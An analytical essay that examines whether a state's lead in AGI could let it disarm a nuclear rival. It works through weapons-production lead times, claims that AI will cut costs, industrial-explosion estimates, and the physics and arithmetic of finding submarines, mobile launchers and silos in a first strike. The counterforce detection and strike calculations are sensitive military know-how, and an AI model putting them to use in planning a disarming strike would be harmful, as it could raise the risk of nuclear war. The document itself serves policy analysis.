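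The best time to start developing countermeasures is before the threat exists. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it fears American missile defences, although no existing defence could stop Russia's whole arsenal. The US Navy also prepared early. In 1970 the Soviet Union deployed the Alfa, a submarine capable of about 45 knots. The Americans worried that many more would follow and outrun their torpedoes, so they began developing better ones in 1972. The Soviet Union built only a handful of Alfas, but the improved torpedoes helped the US Navy against ordinary Soviet submarines.

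Such preparation is expensive, and some kinds can be dangerous. Winter-Levy points out that faster launchers are more likely to have accidents. A state that fears losing contact with its forces might also give junior commanders the authority to launch, which would make retaliation more certain but increase the risk of an accidental nuclear war. Nets and decoys do not add to this risk, although rivals may still see them as signs of hostility and respond with more weapons.

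Early preparation also depends on governments taking the threat seriously. Winter-Levy expects nuclear powers to pay close attention because the stakes are so high, but he does not think they are guaranteed to adapt. A government that dismissed the possibility of rapid AI progress might have no countermeasures ready when it noticed what its rival could do.

### An attacker that plans ahead

Proponents can object that a sufficiently capable AI would predict the countermeasures. It might design a sensor that could see through nets and recognise decoys, and hold it back until both features worked. The rival's obvious responses would then fail, and the rival would have to find others while the AI's owner still had the advantage.

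Preparing for a rival's countermeasures in advance is a real advantage, and human planners already try to do it. But the attacker has to prepare for every countermeasure that would save a large part of the rival's force, because the rival needs only one to work. If the rival uses five independent countermeasures, any one of which would be enough, and the attacker has an 80% chance of defeating each, the attacker has only about a 33% chance of defeating all five. Preparing for more countermeasures also takes time, and the attacker cannot test its answers against equipment that the rival has not yet built. The defence is weaker if one new method can defeat several countermeasures at once, since they are then not independent.

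AGI's first owner could keep its military capability secret until it attacked. A rival would then have no reason to start on a specific countermeasure, and only earlier preparation could protect it. Secrecy is much less useful for coercion. To coerce a nuclear rival, the owner would have to convince it that its weapons were no longer safe, and the rival could then start working on a countermeasure.

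## Factories, testing and military adoption

A rival has less time to prepare countermeasures if the leading state can turn a new weapon design into a working force within weeks. Critics expect this to take years, however quickly AI produces the design, because the state still has to build the weapon, test it and learn to use it. Proponents reply that AI will also make production much cheaper and faster.

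### From a design to a fielded force

In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon writes that some time will almost always pass between an AGI's idea for a weapon and the weapon's use in war. The weapon must first be engineered and produced, and then the people or robots who will use it have to practise with it.

The maker of a new interceptor missile, for example, needs materials, a factory and many suppliers, and has to show that each supplier's parts are reliable. Engineers test the missile, find faults and change the design. The armed forces adapt their launchers, train crews and agree on a doctrine for when and how to use the missiles. During a war they also have to replace every missile they fire. Some of these steps can overlap, but one missing part can delay everything else.

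Several of the delays are physical. *Scaling Patriot Production* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2026) reports a lead time of 24 months for the newest Patriot interceptor and 30 months for its rocket motor alone. Solid rocket motors take a long time to cure, and qualifying a new supplier takes years. AI might discover a propellant that cures faster, but the maker would then have to test it.

### How long American weapons take

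Mark Cancian and Chris Park collected delivery times for other missiles from Pentagon budget documents in *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The best figure for entirely new weapons comes from the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The assessment covers 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive programmes.

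| American weapon | Time to first delivery | Counted from |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot interceptor, newest version | 24 months | Contract |
| Tomahawk cruise missile | 34 months | Contract |
| JASSM air-launched cruise missile | 36 months | Contract |
| SM-3 and SM-6 naval interceptors | 36 to 39 months | Funding by Congress |
| Major new weapon system, on average | More than 12 years | Start of the programme |

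Factories already make all the missiles in the table. A weapon that AGI had just invented would be more like the entry in the last row.

The 2026 war with Iran showed how quickly a modern force can use up its weapons. In 39 days the United States fired more than 1,000 Tomahawks, over five years' production at the recent rate of fewer than 200 a year. Cancian and Park expect it to finish replacing them in late 2030. They conclude that the problem is time rather than money, because Congress and the administration both support spending more. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran*, the Pentagon's inspector general reported "strategic inventory shortfalls" and bottlenecks in resupply. President Trump, by contrast, said in September that the country had more munitions than it could ever think of using.

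This supports Weisiger's argument that the rate of resupply would limit an army equipped with AGI. Resupply matters less in a disarming nuclear strike, which would be over in hours. But the attacker would need all its new sensors, drones and interceptors in place beforehand, so production speed would determine how soon it could strike.

The Pentagon has tried to go faster by using a special procedure for rapid prototyping and fielding, which should take no more than five years. But GAO found that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 relied on immature technologies, as any radically new weapon would at first, and that programmes were ending without a weapon the forces could use.

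Ships take even longer to build. CBO (2026), the budget office of Congress, reports that a 2024 Navy review found the first Columbia-class missile submarine 12 to 16 months late and the Virginia-class attack submarines two to three years late. In 2022 Congress authorised a new class of ocean surveillance ship, which tows sonar to look for submarines, and the Navy has not yet finished designing it. Money has not solved the problem either. The Pentagon has invested more than $10 billion in the companies that build submarines and their parts, and GAO reports that the Pentagon does not know how much more they will need.

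These figures describe one country's procurement habits, mostly in peacetime, and do not show how fast a determined government could move. The United States ordered an average of only 86 Tomahawks a year over the past decade, so nobody had a reason to build a larger factory. In CSIS's *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?*, Jerry McGinn and A.J. Dilts write that such high-performance weapons take 25 to 51 months to manufacture because their makers designed them for performance rather than mass production.

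Simpler weapons arrive much sooner. LUCAS, a $55,000 American attack drone copied from an Iranian one, took 18 months to develop. The Pentagon signed an agreement for a cheap ground-launched cruise missile in May 2026 and expects the first 1,000 in 2027. An AI that designed weapons for easy manufacture might therefore avoid much of the usual delay. *Ukraine, the US Defense Industrial Base*, an article from the National Defense University, identifies other obstacles in past attempts to raise munitions production, including obsolete components and poor knowledge of who supplies whom. AI might help with these by redesigning parts and tracing supply chains, but adding factory capacity would still take time.

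### Learning to use new weapons

A delivered weapon is of little use until commanders know how to use it. McGinn and Dilts point out commanders trust the systems they have used before, and would have to develop the same confidence in the cheap new missiles. New weapons may also require changes to old equipment. Japan, for example, had to modify a destroyer before it could fire Tomahawks.

AI could shorten some of this work. Each human drone pilot needs training, but a program that flies one drone well can fly a million copies of it. A force with fewer people also has fewer habits to change. However, its leaders would have to trust the AI more, since it would make decisions that experienced officers used to make. They could build that trust through exercises, which take time, or skip the exercises and accept the risk.

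Fearon thinks the most important military effect of AGI may be in industry. The state that gained most would be the one that found a way to make its defence factories radically more productive than anyone else's. He expects this to depend more on society and government than on AGI, because it requires solving political and organisational problems, including who gains and who loses from the change. His view is plausible for the United States, where problems with shipbuilding have persisted through repeated reforms. It also suggests that the first state to build AGI might not be the first to benefit from it.

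This concession matters because a state with a far more productive arms industry could achieve military dominance below the nuclear level. Fearon denies only that it could use its factories to take over, or even coerce, a nuclear-armed state such as North Korea.

### Pimpale's case for a tenfold saving

In his June 2026 article, Pimpale argues that AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, even without better robots, because most of the cost of aerospace equipment comes from intellectual work. Manual workers would still assemble the product, while each engineer would direct many AI agents and do only what the agents could not, such as running experiments.

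His evidence comes from the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28% to 48% of their spending. Administration, which includes finance, legal work and sales, is another 21% to 22%. The remaining 31% to 51% is the cost of producing what they sell, which combines welding and assembly with engineering, materials and purchased parts.

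If AI cut the cost of research and administration by 90% and left production costs unchanged, the company with the higher production share would still spend about 56% of what it spends now, and the other about 38%. Their products would be 1.8 and 2.6 times cheaper, well short of ten times.

| Change in costs | Production is 51% of spending | Production is 31% of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Research and administration fall by 90% | 1.8 times cheaper | 2.6 times cheaper |
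| Research and administration become free | 2.0 times cheaper | 3.2 times cheaper |
| Research and administration fall by 90%, production by 50% | 3.3 times cheaper | 4.5 times cheaper |
| Everything falls by 90% | 10 times cheaper | 10 times cheaper |

Pimpale's forecast therefore requires production to become much cheaper too. He expects this because much of the price of purchased parts also pays for intellectual work. His example is the star tracker, a device that measures which way a satellite is pointing. One can cost over $100,000, although its camera sensor, housing and processor may cost only a few thousand dollars. Most of the rest pays for development and for tests to qualify the device for use in space, which the maker must spread over few sales.

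He expects larger savings on military products. Defence contractors have to produce more documentation, which AI could write. They also have to hire from the limited pool of people with security clearances, which raises wages, while a government would need to clear an AI only once. He also cites a 2021 study by Edward Felten and colleagues that placed aerospace manufacturing in the 70th percentile of industries for exposure to AI. But exposure measures how much AI's abilities overlap with people's work, which does not translate directly into lower costs.

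The star tracker example shows that a company's accounts understate the share of costs that goes to intellectual work, because some of that work is included in the price of parts. But even a small share of physical costs limits the saving. Suppose 10% of a product's cost, traced back through all the suppliers, paid for physical labour, materials and energy that AI could not make cheaper. If everything else became 90% cheaper, the product would still cost 19% of its original price. With a physical share of 20%, it would cost 28%.

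There is also a problem with using low production volumes as evidence. Suppose a company spends $9.7 million on developing and qualifying a star tracker whose parts cost $3,000. If it sells 100, each has to bring in $100,000. If AI cuts the development cost by 90%, the price falls to $12,700, a saving of nearly eight times. But if the company sells 10,000 without any help from AI, the price falls to about $4,000, and AI would then reduce it only to about $3,100. (These numbers are illustrative.)

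A state that wanted to disarm a nuclear rival would have to buy satellites, drones and interceptors in very large numbers. A huge order might well make them ten times cheaper than today's equivalents, but much of the saving would come from the size of the order, and a rival with weaker AI could also save by buying its own weapons in bulk. The leader's advantage from AI would be greatest for prototypes and other equipment needed only in small numbers.

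Cheaper weapons would not necessarily arrive much sooner. Pimpale accepts in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that even an infinitely capable AI would eventually stop speeding up research, because it would be waiting for people to run experiments. This is an instance of Amdahl's law, by which the part of a task that cannot be sped up limits how fast the whole can go. If a third of a 12-year weapons programme is construction and testing that cannot be sped up, the programme will take at least four years, however fast the design work is.

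Pimpale estimates that a state would need two to five years to break out after gaining a large enough AI lead. In that time it would have to field several kinds of weapon that do not exist today. The Pentagon now takes more than 12 years on average to field one. Pimpale's timeline is possible if the government abandons its usual procedures, but even two years is several times longer than the few months by which China trailed the United States in AI in 2026.

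### Robots that build robots

Robots could remove the limit that physical labour sets on Pimpale's savings. If robots could do most manual work, they could build factories that make more robots, which would build more factories. Proponents call the resulting growth an industrial explosion. Aschenbrenner's slower scenario, with its millions of interceptors and billions of drones, depends on growth like this.

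The most detailed estimate comes from *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Binder starts from US government tables that record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017 and the buildings and machines each one used. In the model, he replaces the human workers with robots and computer chips, then uses a method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann to calculate how fast the whole system could grow if it put all its output into making more of itself.

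Binder calculates that if AI could operate robots as well as people operate machines, output would double about once a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays. His calculation does not depend on any new science beyond that. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and because extra factories would be useless without extra workers. A $30,000 robot that replaced a worker paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of continuous operation.

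But Binder expects the first doubling of total production to take several years, because robots and the machine tools for making them are now scarce. Electricity generation would take about four years to double for the first time.

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. If demand suddenly became almost unlimited at the end of 2027, the paper estimates that annual production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million if things went well. The scarcest parts would be high-precision reducers, gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. The estimate excludes robots that build robots, which the paper expects to matter only after the first waves of production, and assumes that ordinary human managers are in charge.

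*The Industrial Explosion*, by the research organisation Forethought, is much bolder. It describes three phases, in which AI first directs human workers, then runs robot factories, and finally builds with atomic precision. It suggests that robots might eventually double their numbers in days or weeks, partly because products get cheaper as their makers gain experience and partly because small organisms such as fruit flies already multiply this fast. Extrapolating the effect of experience gives doubling times anywhere from a few days to less than a second, depending on the assumptions, and a range that wide is a reason to give the extrapolation little weight. Forethought also warns that factories or infrastructure might improve more slowly than robots and limit overall growth.

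One reader of the Forethought essay objected online that a new mine usually takes more than a decade of exploration and study, then nearly two years of planning and permits and about two and a half years of construction. Tom Davidson of Forethought answered that robots could work on many mines at once. If robots doubled every year and a mine took three years, each three-year cycle could open eight times as many mines as the last. Slow projects therefore need not limit the eventual growth rate, but the first new mines would still take three years.

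Another reader noted that a solar panel takes one to four years to generate the energy needed to make another, so a solar-powered factory could not copy itself in weeks. Others replied that better panels or fusion might shorten that time, which is possible but assumes a further breakthrough. Binder finds that an economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double.

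Davidson conceded that Forethought's estimate assumes society reinvests all its output. At today's reinvestment rate of about 20%, each doubling would take five times as long. Binder's estimate is less sensitive to this, since he finds that an automated economy reinvesting half its output would still double every 20 months. Construction delays are a bigger problem for the fastest forecasts. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3*, from Binder's longer series, notes that these delays matter more as growth speeds up.

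An earlier review, *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), considered nine counterarguments and found most of them unlikely to be decisive. It concluded that explosive growth was plausible but that nobody should yet be highly confident of it, partly because of regulation and physical bottlenecks. That is still a fair judgement. Binder makes a good case that an automated economy could grow very fast, but his tables cannot show when AI will be able to run one.

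For military purposes, the length of the leader's head start matters as much as the growth rate. Binder calculates that if output doubled every year, a two-year head start would give the leader four times its rival's production, while a six-month head start would give it only 1.4 times. If output doubled every week, an eight-week head start would give it 256 times. Decisive advantage through industrial production therefore requires either a lead of years or growth near Forethought's upper estimates.

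The leader in AI may also start with less industry. If China had twice the relevant industrial capacity when the explosion began, a one-year American head start would only bring the United States level with it. Denain and Rivière find that a new factory can take as little as six to nine months to build in China but two years or more in most Western countries, although American firms could convert car plants in six to ten months. In the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and his colleague Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states could lose the race to AGI but still achieve industrial dominance.

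### Advantages that need only software

Almost none of these delays would apply to a capability that was purely software. The leading state could copy it onto every suitable computer within hours and would need no new mines, factories or suppliers. Cyberattack is the obvious example, and Weisiger considers it the area where AGI would most plausibly do significantly better than people. Someone would still have to test the software and decide to trust it, but that might take weeks instead of years.

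Software could also improve the forces a state already has, by making drones better at finding targets or headquarters quicker at planning. The gain would be limited by the number of weapons, such as Tomahawk missiles, that the state had in stock.

Proponents therefore face a trade-off between speed and power. The leader could field new software before a rival adapted, but software alone cannot sink a submarine. The satellites, underwater drones and interceptors in Pimpale's plan might do more to disarm a nuclear power, but they would take years to build, and much of the work would be visible to others. The most dangerous case would be the one Winter-Levy described, in which software extracts much more from intelligence a state already collects, because the leader might then not need most of the new satellites.

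## Finding and destroying a rival's nuclear forces

Even if the leading state fields its new weapons before its rivals are ready, a nuclear-armed rival can still threaten the leading state's cities. The fourth premise of the case for decisive advantage is that AI would overcome this threat. The most direct way would be a "splendid first strike", which destroys all of the rival's nuclear forces before they can be used.

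The difficulty depends partly on when the attack comes. Pimpale points out that in peacetime most of a nuclear arsenal sits in known places: silos, submarine ports, bomber airfields, and the garrisons where Russia and China keep their mobile launchers. A surprise attacker would have to find only the few submarines at sea, then hit everything else before the rival's leaders could order a launch. A rival on alert sends more submarines to sea and moves its launchers onto the roads. A surprise attack is therefore the easiest kind, but it would take months of coordinated preparation, and Pimpale accepts that one leak could put the rival on alert.

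### Why submarines are hard to find

Seawater blocks radar, so navies look for submarines mainly by listening, but submarines make little noise. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, cites the 2009 collision of a British and a French missile submarine in the Atlantic as a sign of how hard such vessels are to detect, even for each other. He also cites a Chinese naval study of the Miyako Strait, a passage 250 km wide between Japanese islands. The study estimated that an American warship towing a line of microphones would detect a slow-moving submarine from only 1 to 6 km away, while a large array on the seabed would detect it from 5 to 63 km.

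Making a detector more sensitive does not solve the problem of finding submarines, because it then reports more background noise as submarines. Searching a large sea involves judging thousands or millions of signals an hour, nearly all of them from empty water. Even with a tiny false alarm rate, false contacts can far outnumber real ones.

AI might help through sensor fusion. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy describes the most plausible version, in which AI combines sonar with magnetic detectors, satellite radar, intercepted messages and reports from undersea drones, and picks out faint patterns that people would miss. Stefanick finds that neural networks improve some sonar tasks, especially when engineers combine them with knowledge of ocean physics, but still perform worse as the signal weakens relative to the noise. He also thinks they will help the defender more, because a navy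 can collect far more training data from fixed sensors in its own waters.

Sanchez (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*. He examined quantum sensors, AI, satellites and advanced acoustics, and found that only using AI to process passive sonar would gradually improve detection. He considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. The Hoover Institution is less sure, and suggests that undersea drones, quantum sensors and seabed sensors might transform submarine operations in the late 2030s and 2040s. AI could make this happen sooner by speeding up research, although it would not change the physics of sound in water.

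### A search for five submarines

Stefanick illustrates the scale of the search with a simple calculation. Five Russian or Chinese missile submarines patrol 3 million square kilometres of sea. Ten American attack submarines hunt them at 10 km per hour, and each detects anything within 10 km. He assumes, in the hunters' favour, that they already know which fifth of the sea each target is in, have no false alarms, and face no interference.

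Each hunter sweeps a path 20 km wide, so it covers 200 square kilometres an hour. Two hunters would need about 63 days to cover one target's area of 600,000 square kilometres. If the targets stayed still, the hunters would then have found them all. But a moving target may wander into water that the hunters have already searched, so the chance of finding it within *t* days is about

1 − e^(−*t*/63).

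After 180 days, the chance of finding any given submarine is about 95%, but the chance of finding all five is only 77%. After 60 days, the chance of finding all five is about 10%.

By the same formula, AI would have to help the hunters cover water about 41 times as fast to give them a 95% chance of finding all five within a week. Ten times the detection range and four times as many hunters would almost be enough. But that would mean a range of 100 km, farther than the Chinese study expected a large seabed array to detect even a fast submarine, and the search would need 40 of the 50 attack submarines that the US Navy had in 2022. The hunters would also have to follow each target they found until they had found the rest.

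A more practical method is to wait outside the rival's ports and follow each submarine as it leaves, as the US Navy often did in the Cold War. This avoids having to search for the submarines, but the defender also knows where to look for the followers. A missile submarine can lead its follower past its own side's sensors, a tactic that Cold War analysts called "delousing". Following by sound alone also requires the follower to be quieter than its target and able to move faster without being detected. Stefanick thinks it very unlikely that the United States will regain the large acoustic advantage it had over the Soviet Union.

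### Protected waters and undersea drones

The United States hides its missile submarines in tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean. China and Russia mostly keep theirs in protected waters near home, known as bastions, where the area to search is smaller but the searcher is in much more danger. The defender can use aircraft, mines and active sonar, which sends out pulses of sound and listens for echoes. These pulses reveal the sender's position, but a defender near its own coast has less need to hide than the searcher does.

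In a bastion, both sides are searching. Suppose a hunter would find its target once every 60 days on average, but the defender's sensors would detect the hunter once every 20 days. The defender then has a three in four chance of detecting the hunter first. The defender can improve these odds by adding sensors, which is usually cheaper than adding attack submarines.

Decoys make submarines even harder to find. A Russian design bureau advertises an undersea drone called Surrogat, with a range of about 1,400 km, that can imitate a submarine and lay a false trail. A simpler decoy plays a recording of a submarine. This can be convincing in shallow water, because distant sounds lose the high frequencies that might distinguish the recording from a real submarine. Natural conditions also help submarines hide. Background noise in the deep South China Sea can vary by a factor of 100 between winter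 and summer.

Undersea drones might replace attack submarines as hunters, and they would be much cheaper to lose. Their main weakness is energy. A Chinese study calculated that a large drone with an advanced power system could travel about 2,780 km at 9.3 km per hour. That is less than two weeks of continuous travel, while a missile submarine stays out for months, so drones would have to follow a submarine in relays. Stefanick assumes that a drone can signal its replacement from up to 10 km away. Since nobody knows where the submarine will go, a replacement has to be within reach everywhere. Spacing drones 10 km apart over 10 million square kilometres of ocean would take 100,000 of them, with many more in transit or under repair.

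Pimpale expects AI to provide the autonomy such drones need, and suggests powering them with small nuclear reactors. Stefanick answers that a reactor-powered drone would need the same elaborate quieting as a modern submarine, and would cost nearly as much. AI might reduce that cost, but the number of drones needed depends mainly on how far they can communicate without being overheard. Covering the same area would take about 1,000 drones if they could safely signal over 100 km, and 10 million if they could safely signal over only 1 km. Stefanick thinks even a 10 km signal would probably be loud enough for the submarine to hear.

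Pimpale's main objection to Stefanick is that AI may not advance equally on both sides. A state with a long lead might field new sensors in two to four years, while Pimpale expects a new class of submarine to take at least five to seven years even with very advanced AI. But the defender could add mines, decoys and seabed sensors to its existing defences much sooner.

China may itself be trying to make submarines easier to detect. In testimony to a US congressional commission, Horowitz (2026) described Chinese work on undersea drones and a programme called Transparent Oceans, but warned that public information is limited and his conclusions are tentative.

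### Detecting submarines from space

Satellites could search the whole ocean without entering a rival's waters, so they would be the greatest danger to American submarines. Pimpale expects AI to make large fleets of satellites and drones affordable. He argues that the main technologies for a disarming strike are already known, but are too expensive or too slow to deploy on the necessary scale. He argues this most strongly about missile defence, where he says the obstacle has been cost and production volume rather than physics. He is more cautious about submarines, conceding that several detection methods have "hard physical limits". More spending would overcome only some of these limits.

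One proposed method of finding submarines is lidar, which fires laser pulses into the sea and measures the returning light. Pimpale writes that it can detect submarines down to 200 metres and China is developing a version that would reach 500 metres. Stefanick calculates that a satellite would need a laser of about 2 kilowatts firing 2,000 pulses a second to land three pulses on a submarine as the satellite passed over. Each satellite would search only a narrow line beneath it, but a rich state could launch more.

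More spending does much less to increase the depth lidar can search. Suppose each metre of water removes 2% of the light, which is about as clear as the open ocean gets. A pulse that travels 200 metres down and back returns with about 1/3,200 of its light. At 500 metres, it returns with about one part in 600 million. Making the laser ten times as powerful would add only about 57 metres of depth, so a submarine could cancel this very expensive improvement by diving that much deeper, if its hull allows. Lidar also fails under cloud, which covers the Taiwan Strait between half and four-fifths of the time. Pimpale replies that the attacker can wait for a clear day, but every submarine would have to be under clear sky on the same day.

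Radar penetrates cloud but not water, so radar satellites would have to detect the faint disturbance that a submarine's wake makes at the surface. Stefanick quotes Chinese researchers who found in simulations that the chance of detection "decreases dramatically" if the vessel is slow or deep, or the wind is strong. Missile submarines on patrol are usually slow and deep. More satellites would provide more images, and AI might combine many weak traces into a track, but waves and ship wakes would produce false tracks too. Neither radar nor lidar can detect a submarine under sea ice.

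Magnetic sensors carried by aircraft or drones offer better support for Pimpale's view. A submarine's steel hull disturbs the earth's magnetic field enough for ordinary instruments to detect it from about 1 km away, and some developers claim that new quantum sensors can do so from 6 km. If that is true, an aircraft flying at 500 km per hour could search 6,000 square kilometres an hour, 30 times as much as one of Stefanick's attack submarines. A fleet of 500 such aircraft could cover 30 million square kilometres of ocean in ten hours, so in this case cheap drones might remove an obstacle to finding submarines.

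But this calculation assumes that the sensors never miss a submarine or raise a false alarm. The magnetic disturbance shrinks with the cube of the distance, so it is 216 times weaker at 6 km than at 1 km. Stefanick also expects decoys to fool such sensitive instruments easily. In a bastion, the aircraft would also have to survive the rival's air defences. Sanchez examined quantum sensors and does not count them among the technologies that would improve detection.

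Pimpale's most speculative suggestion is to find submarines by detecting neutrinos, tiny particles that every working nuclear reactor gives off and no shield can stop. Neutrinos are hard to detect because nearly all of them also pass straight through detectors. Pimpale is encouraged by a recent experiment in which a detector containing only 3 kg of material picked up neutrinos from a reactor. However, the number of neutrinos falls with the square of the distance, so a detector 200 km from a reactor receives one hundred-millionth as many as one 20 metres away. He hopes that a quantum effect could make detectors vastly more sensitive, but admits that nobody knows whether this is physically possible.

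A cheap fleet could therefore search more of the ocean more often, but with most of these methods a deep, slow submarine would not be much easier to detect. The case for transparent oceans depends on better magnetic sensors or a future discovery.

### Mobile launchers

A truck carrying a missile is much easier to see than a submarine. Pimpale considers finding mobile launchers the most achievable part of a disarming strike, and thinks a state could build the necessary satellites today without AI. The United States is already developing a constellation to track moving vehicles and plans to launch the first satellites in 2028. AI would help mainly with analysing the images. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States probably has more data than its analysts can process, and that states parade their launchers in public, which provides pictures for training an AI to recognise them.

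A mobile launcher survives by moving while the attacker can't see it. If it drives at 40 km per hour, the area where it might be grows with the square of the time since the last sighting.

| Time since last sighting | Furthest the launcher can be | Area it could be in |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 20 km | About 1,260 square km |
| 10 minutes | 6.7 km | About 140 square km |
| 1 minute | 0.7 km | About 1.4 square km |

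Roads and mountains make the real area smaller. According to Pimpale, radar satellites now pass over a given region about every 30 minutes, so more frequent coverage would make a great difference. But the attacker must also keep watching while its missile is in flight. Even a missile from a submarine near the coast may take up to ten minutes to arrive, and the launcher can drive nearly 7 km in that time. The attacker would have to redirect the warhead in flight or bombard the whole area with several warheads.

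MacDonald (2023), in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, argues that earlier studies underestimated how hard it is to find mobile missiles because they assumed that states would operate their launchers badly. He modelled an attacker combining several kinds of sensor, including satellite radar, and concluded that simple changes in how crews operate can easily protect the missiles today, and that technical countermeasures could protect them into the near future.

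Pimpale, who draws on later work by MacDonald, lists several of these methods. Crews can stay in shelters while a satellite passes and drive between passes. They can also hide in deep valleys, which radar satellites cannot image because they view the ground at an angle. The defender can jam the radar or build decoy launchers, though decoys also need crews. Lalwani adds that in a crisis the defender could attack the satellites, which would open gaps in coverage but be highly provocative.

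Once satellites watch continuously, launchers can no longer avoid detection by moving between satellite passes, so the defender would have to hide the roads. Metal mesh over a road blocks radar, and fabric over the mesh blocks cameras. Pimpale suggests that the attacker could respond by using satellite lasers to detect engine exhaust seeping through the cover. The defender could then seal and ventilate the covered roads, switch the launchers to electric power, or drive ordinary lorries through as decoys. He thinks many launchers would survive a strike on a fully protected network, but the defender would have turned a cheap mobile force into an expensive one confined to a few roads.

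MacDonald and Pimpale disagree mainly about whether the defender would have its countermeasures ready in time. Pimpale thinks that mesh and fabric would take only weeks or months to put up, while satellites take at least a year or two to field. A defender that saw the satellites coming could therefore put up the mesh and fabric first. He suggests that the United States might be able to give the defender much less warning by secretly converting Starlink, an existing network of communications satellites, into a radar system. But the American programme to track moving vehicles is public, so Russia and China already have a reason to prepare.

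There is similar concern about mobile launchers for conventional missiles. Wermeling (2026), in *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific*, writes that the survivability of American launchers is in question and may depend on countering Chinese surveillance. However, those launchers would operate in a Pacific war zone, with no vast home territory to hide in.

### Whether tracking is too hard to compute

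Geist argues more generally in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* that tracking is intractable, meaning that the work needed grows so fast with the size of the problem that extra computing power barely helps.

Suppose a satellite sees ten similar trucks on each of five passes, and an analyst wants to track each truck from the first pass to the last. There are about 3.6 million ways to match the trucks on one pass with those on the next. Over all five passes, there are about 1.7 × 10^26 possible combinations of matches, and the number grows rapidly with more trucks or passes.

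But a tracker would not need to check every history. A truck cannot drive 500 km in half an hour, so most of the histories are impossible, and if the trucks are far apart, only one may remain. Proofs of intractability usually concern the worst case, so tracking could still be easy on most days. Geist's argument from complexity therefore does not show that mobile forces will stay hidden.

A better argument for the same conclusion is that the data may not contain the answer. If ten identical trucks drive into a tunnel and later come out in a different order, the images don't show which one carries the missile, and no amount of computing will help. Stefanick reports a similar result for submarines. A tracking method can lose its targets even with unlimited computing power once false alarms exceed a certain density, which depends on the system. The defender can create such conditions with decoys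 and noise.

Good tracking is also not enough for a disarming strike. A method that correctly tracks 95 of 100 launchers would be excellent for most military purposes, but it would leave the defender with five missiles, each of which may carry several warheads. The attacker could reduce its uncertainty by hitting all ten trucks that came out of the tunnel, but the contest would then be over cost rather than computing. A truck is much cheaper than a nuclear warhead, so the defender would usually win unless AI made the attacker's weapons extremely cheap.

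Geist's argument about deception is therefore stronger than his argument about intractability. In a 2019 article that Stefanick cites, Geist and Marjory Blumenthal suggested that deception might be AI's "killer app" in war, since AI is very good at producing fake data. Stefanick expects a smaller effect at sea because a simple recording of a submarine already makes a good decoy there.

### Silos and the accuracy of missiles

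A silo cannot move, so an attacker does not have to search for it. Steel and concrete protect it, as does the likelihood that its missile will have been launched before the attack arrives. The Heritage Foundation's *America's Strategic Deterrent* (2026) argues that destroying a hardened silo would probably take multiple strikes by powerful warheads, so an attacker would need a very large strike to disable the American missile force. Heritage favours nuclear modernisation. Its argument is weaker against an attacker with much more accurate missiles.

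Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that improvements in accuracy and sensors were making nuclear forces easier to destroy. Pimpale cites their observation that many countries already had short- and medium-range missiles that landed within 50 metres of their target half the time, though no intercontinental missile was that accurate. He writes that a 5-kiloton warhead could destroy a hardened silo with an accuracy of 50 metres, and that 0.3 kilotons would be enough at 10 to 15 metres. The explosive power needed is roughly proportional to the cube of the miss distance, so halving the distance cuts the required power to about an eighth.

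Pimpale thinks AI could deliver this accuracy, because much of the work is in signal processing and guidance software. He considers the accuracy important mainly for political reasons. To destroy a silo with a less accurate missile, an attacker has to explode a large warhead at ground level, which throws up radioactive dust. A 1986 study estimated that half-megaton explosions at American silos would kill 100,000 to 200,000 people immediately and fallout would kill another 2.2 to 14.9 million. Pimpale estimates that a strike with 0.3-kiloton warheads would kill tens of thousands, nearly all of them soldiers at the silos.

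This could make a first strike more thinkable, but his estimate leaves out other targets that a splendid first strike would have to hit. Bomber bases are closer to cities, and the 1986 study estimated that attacks on them would immediately kill 4.2 to 6.7 million people. Smaller warheads would reduce this number too, but an attacker would still need large explosions to destroy bombers as they took off, or a submarine whose position it knew only roughly.

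Accuracy also makes no difference if the rival launches its missiles on warning, before the attack reaches their silos. Pimpale estimates that the rival's leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess an attack and order a response. He proposes that the attacker fire missiles on low trajectories from submarines near the rival's coast. These missiles could arrive in under ten minutes, and disrupting the rival's command system might delay its response further. But the more submarines the attacker brings close to the coast, the more likely the rival is to notice one.

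The defender could respond with more silos, better warning sensors or a faster launch procedure. A faster procedure would be cheapest, but would leave less time to recognise a false alarm. Of the three kinds of target, silos give proponents their best case that technology favours the attacker.

### The chance of destroying everything

A splendid first strike has to destroy every target, so even if the chance of failure against each one is small, the chance of overall failure grows with the number of targets. If the attacker destroys each of *n* targets with probability *p*, and the outcomes are independent, it destroys all of them with probability *p*^*n*.

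| Chance of destroying each target | Chance of destroying all 100 | Chance of destroying all 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | About 37% | About 5% |
| 99.9% | About 90% | About 74% |

An attacker's chance of destroying a rival's entire nuclear force cannot exceed its chance of destroying the hardest targets. If it has a 77% chance of finding all five submarines, as in Stefanick's six-month search, its overall chance is at most 77%, however well it does against silos and launchers.

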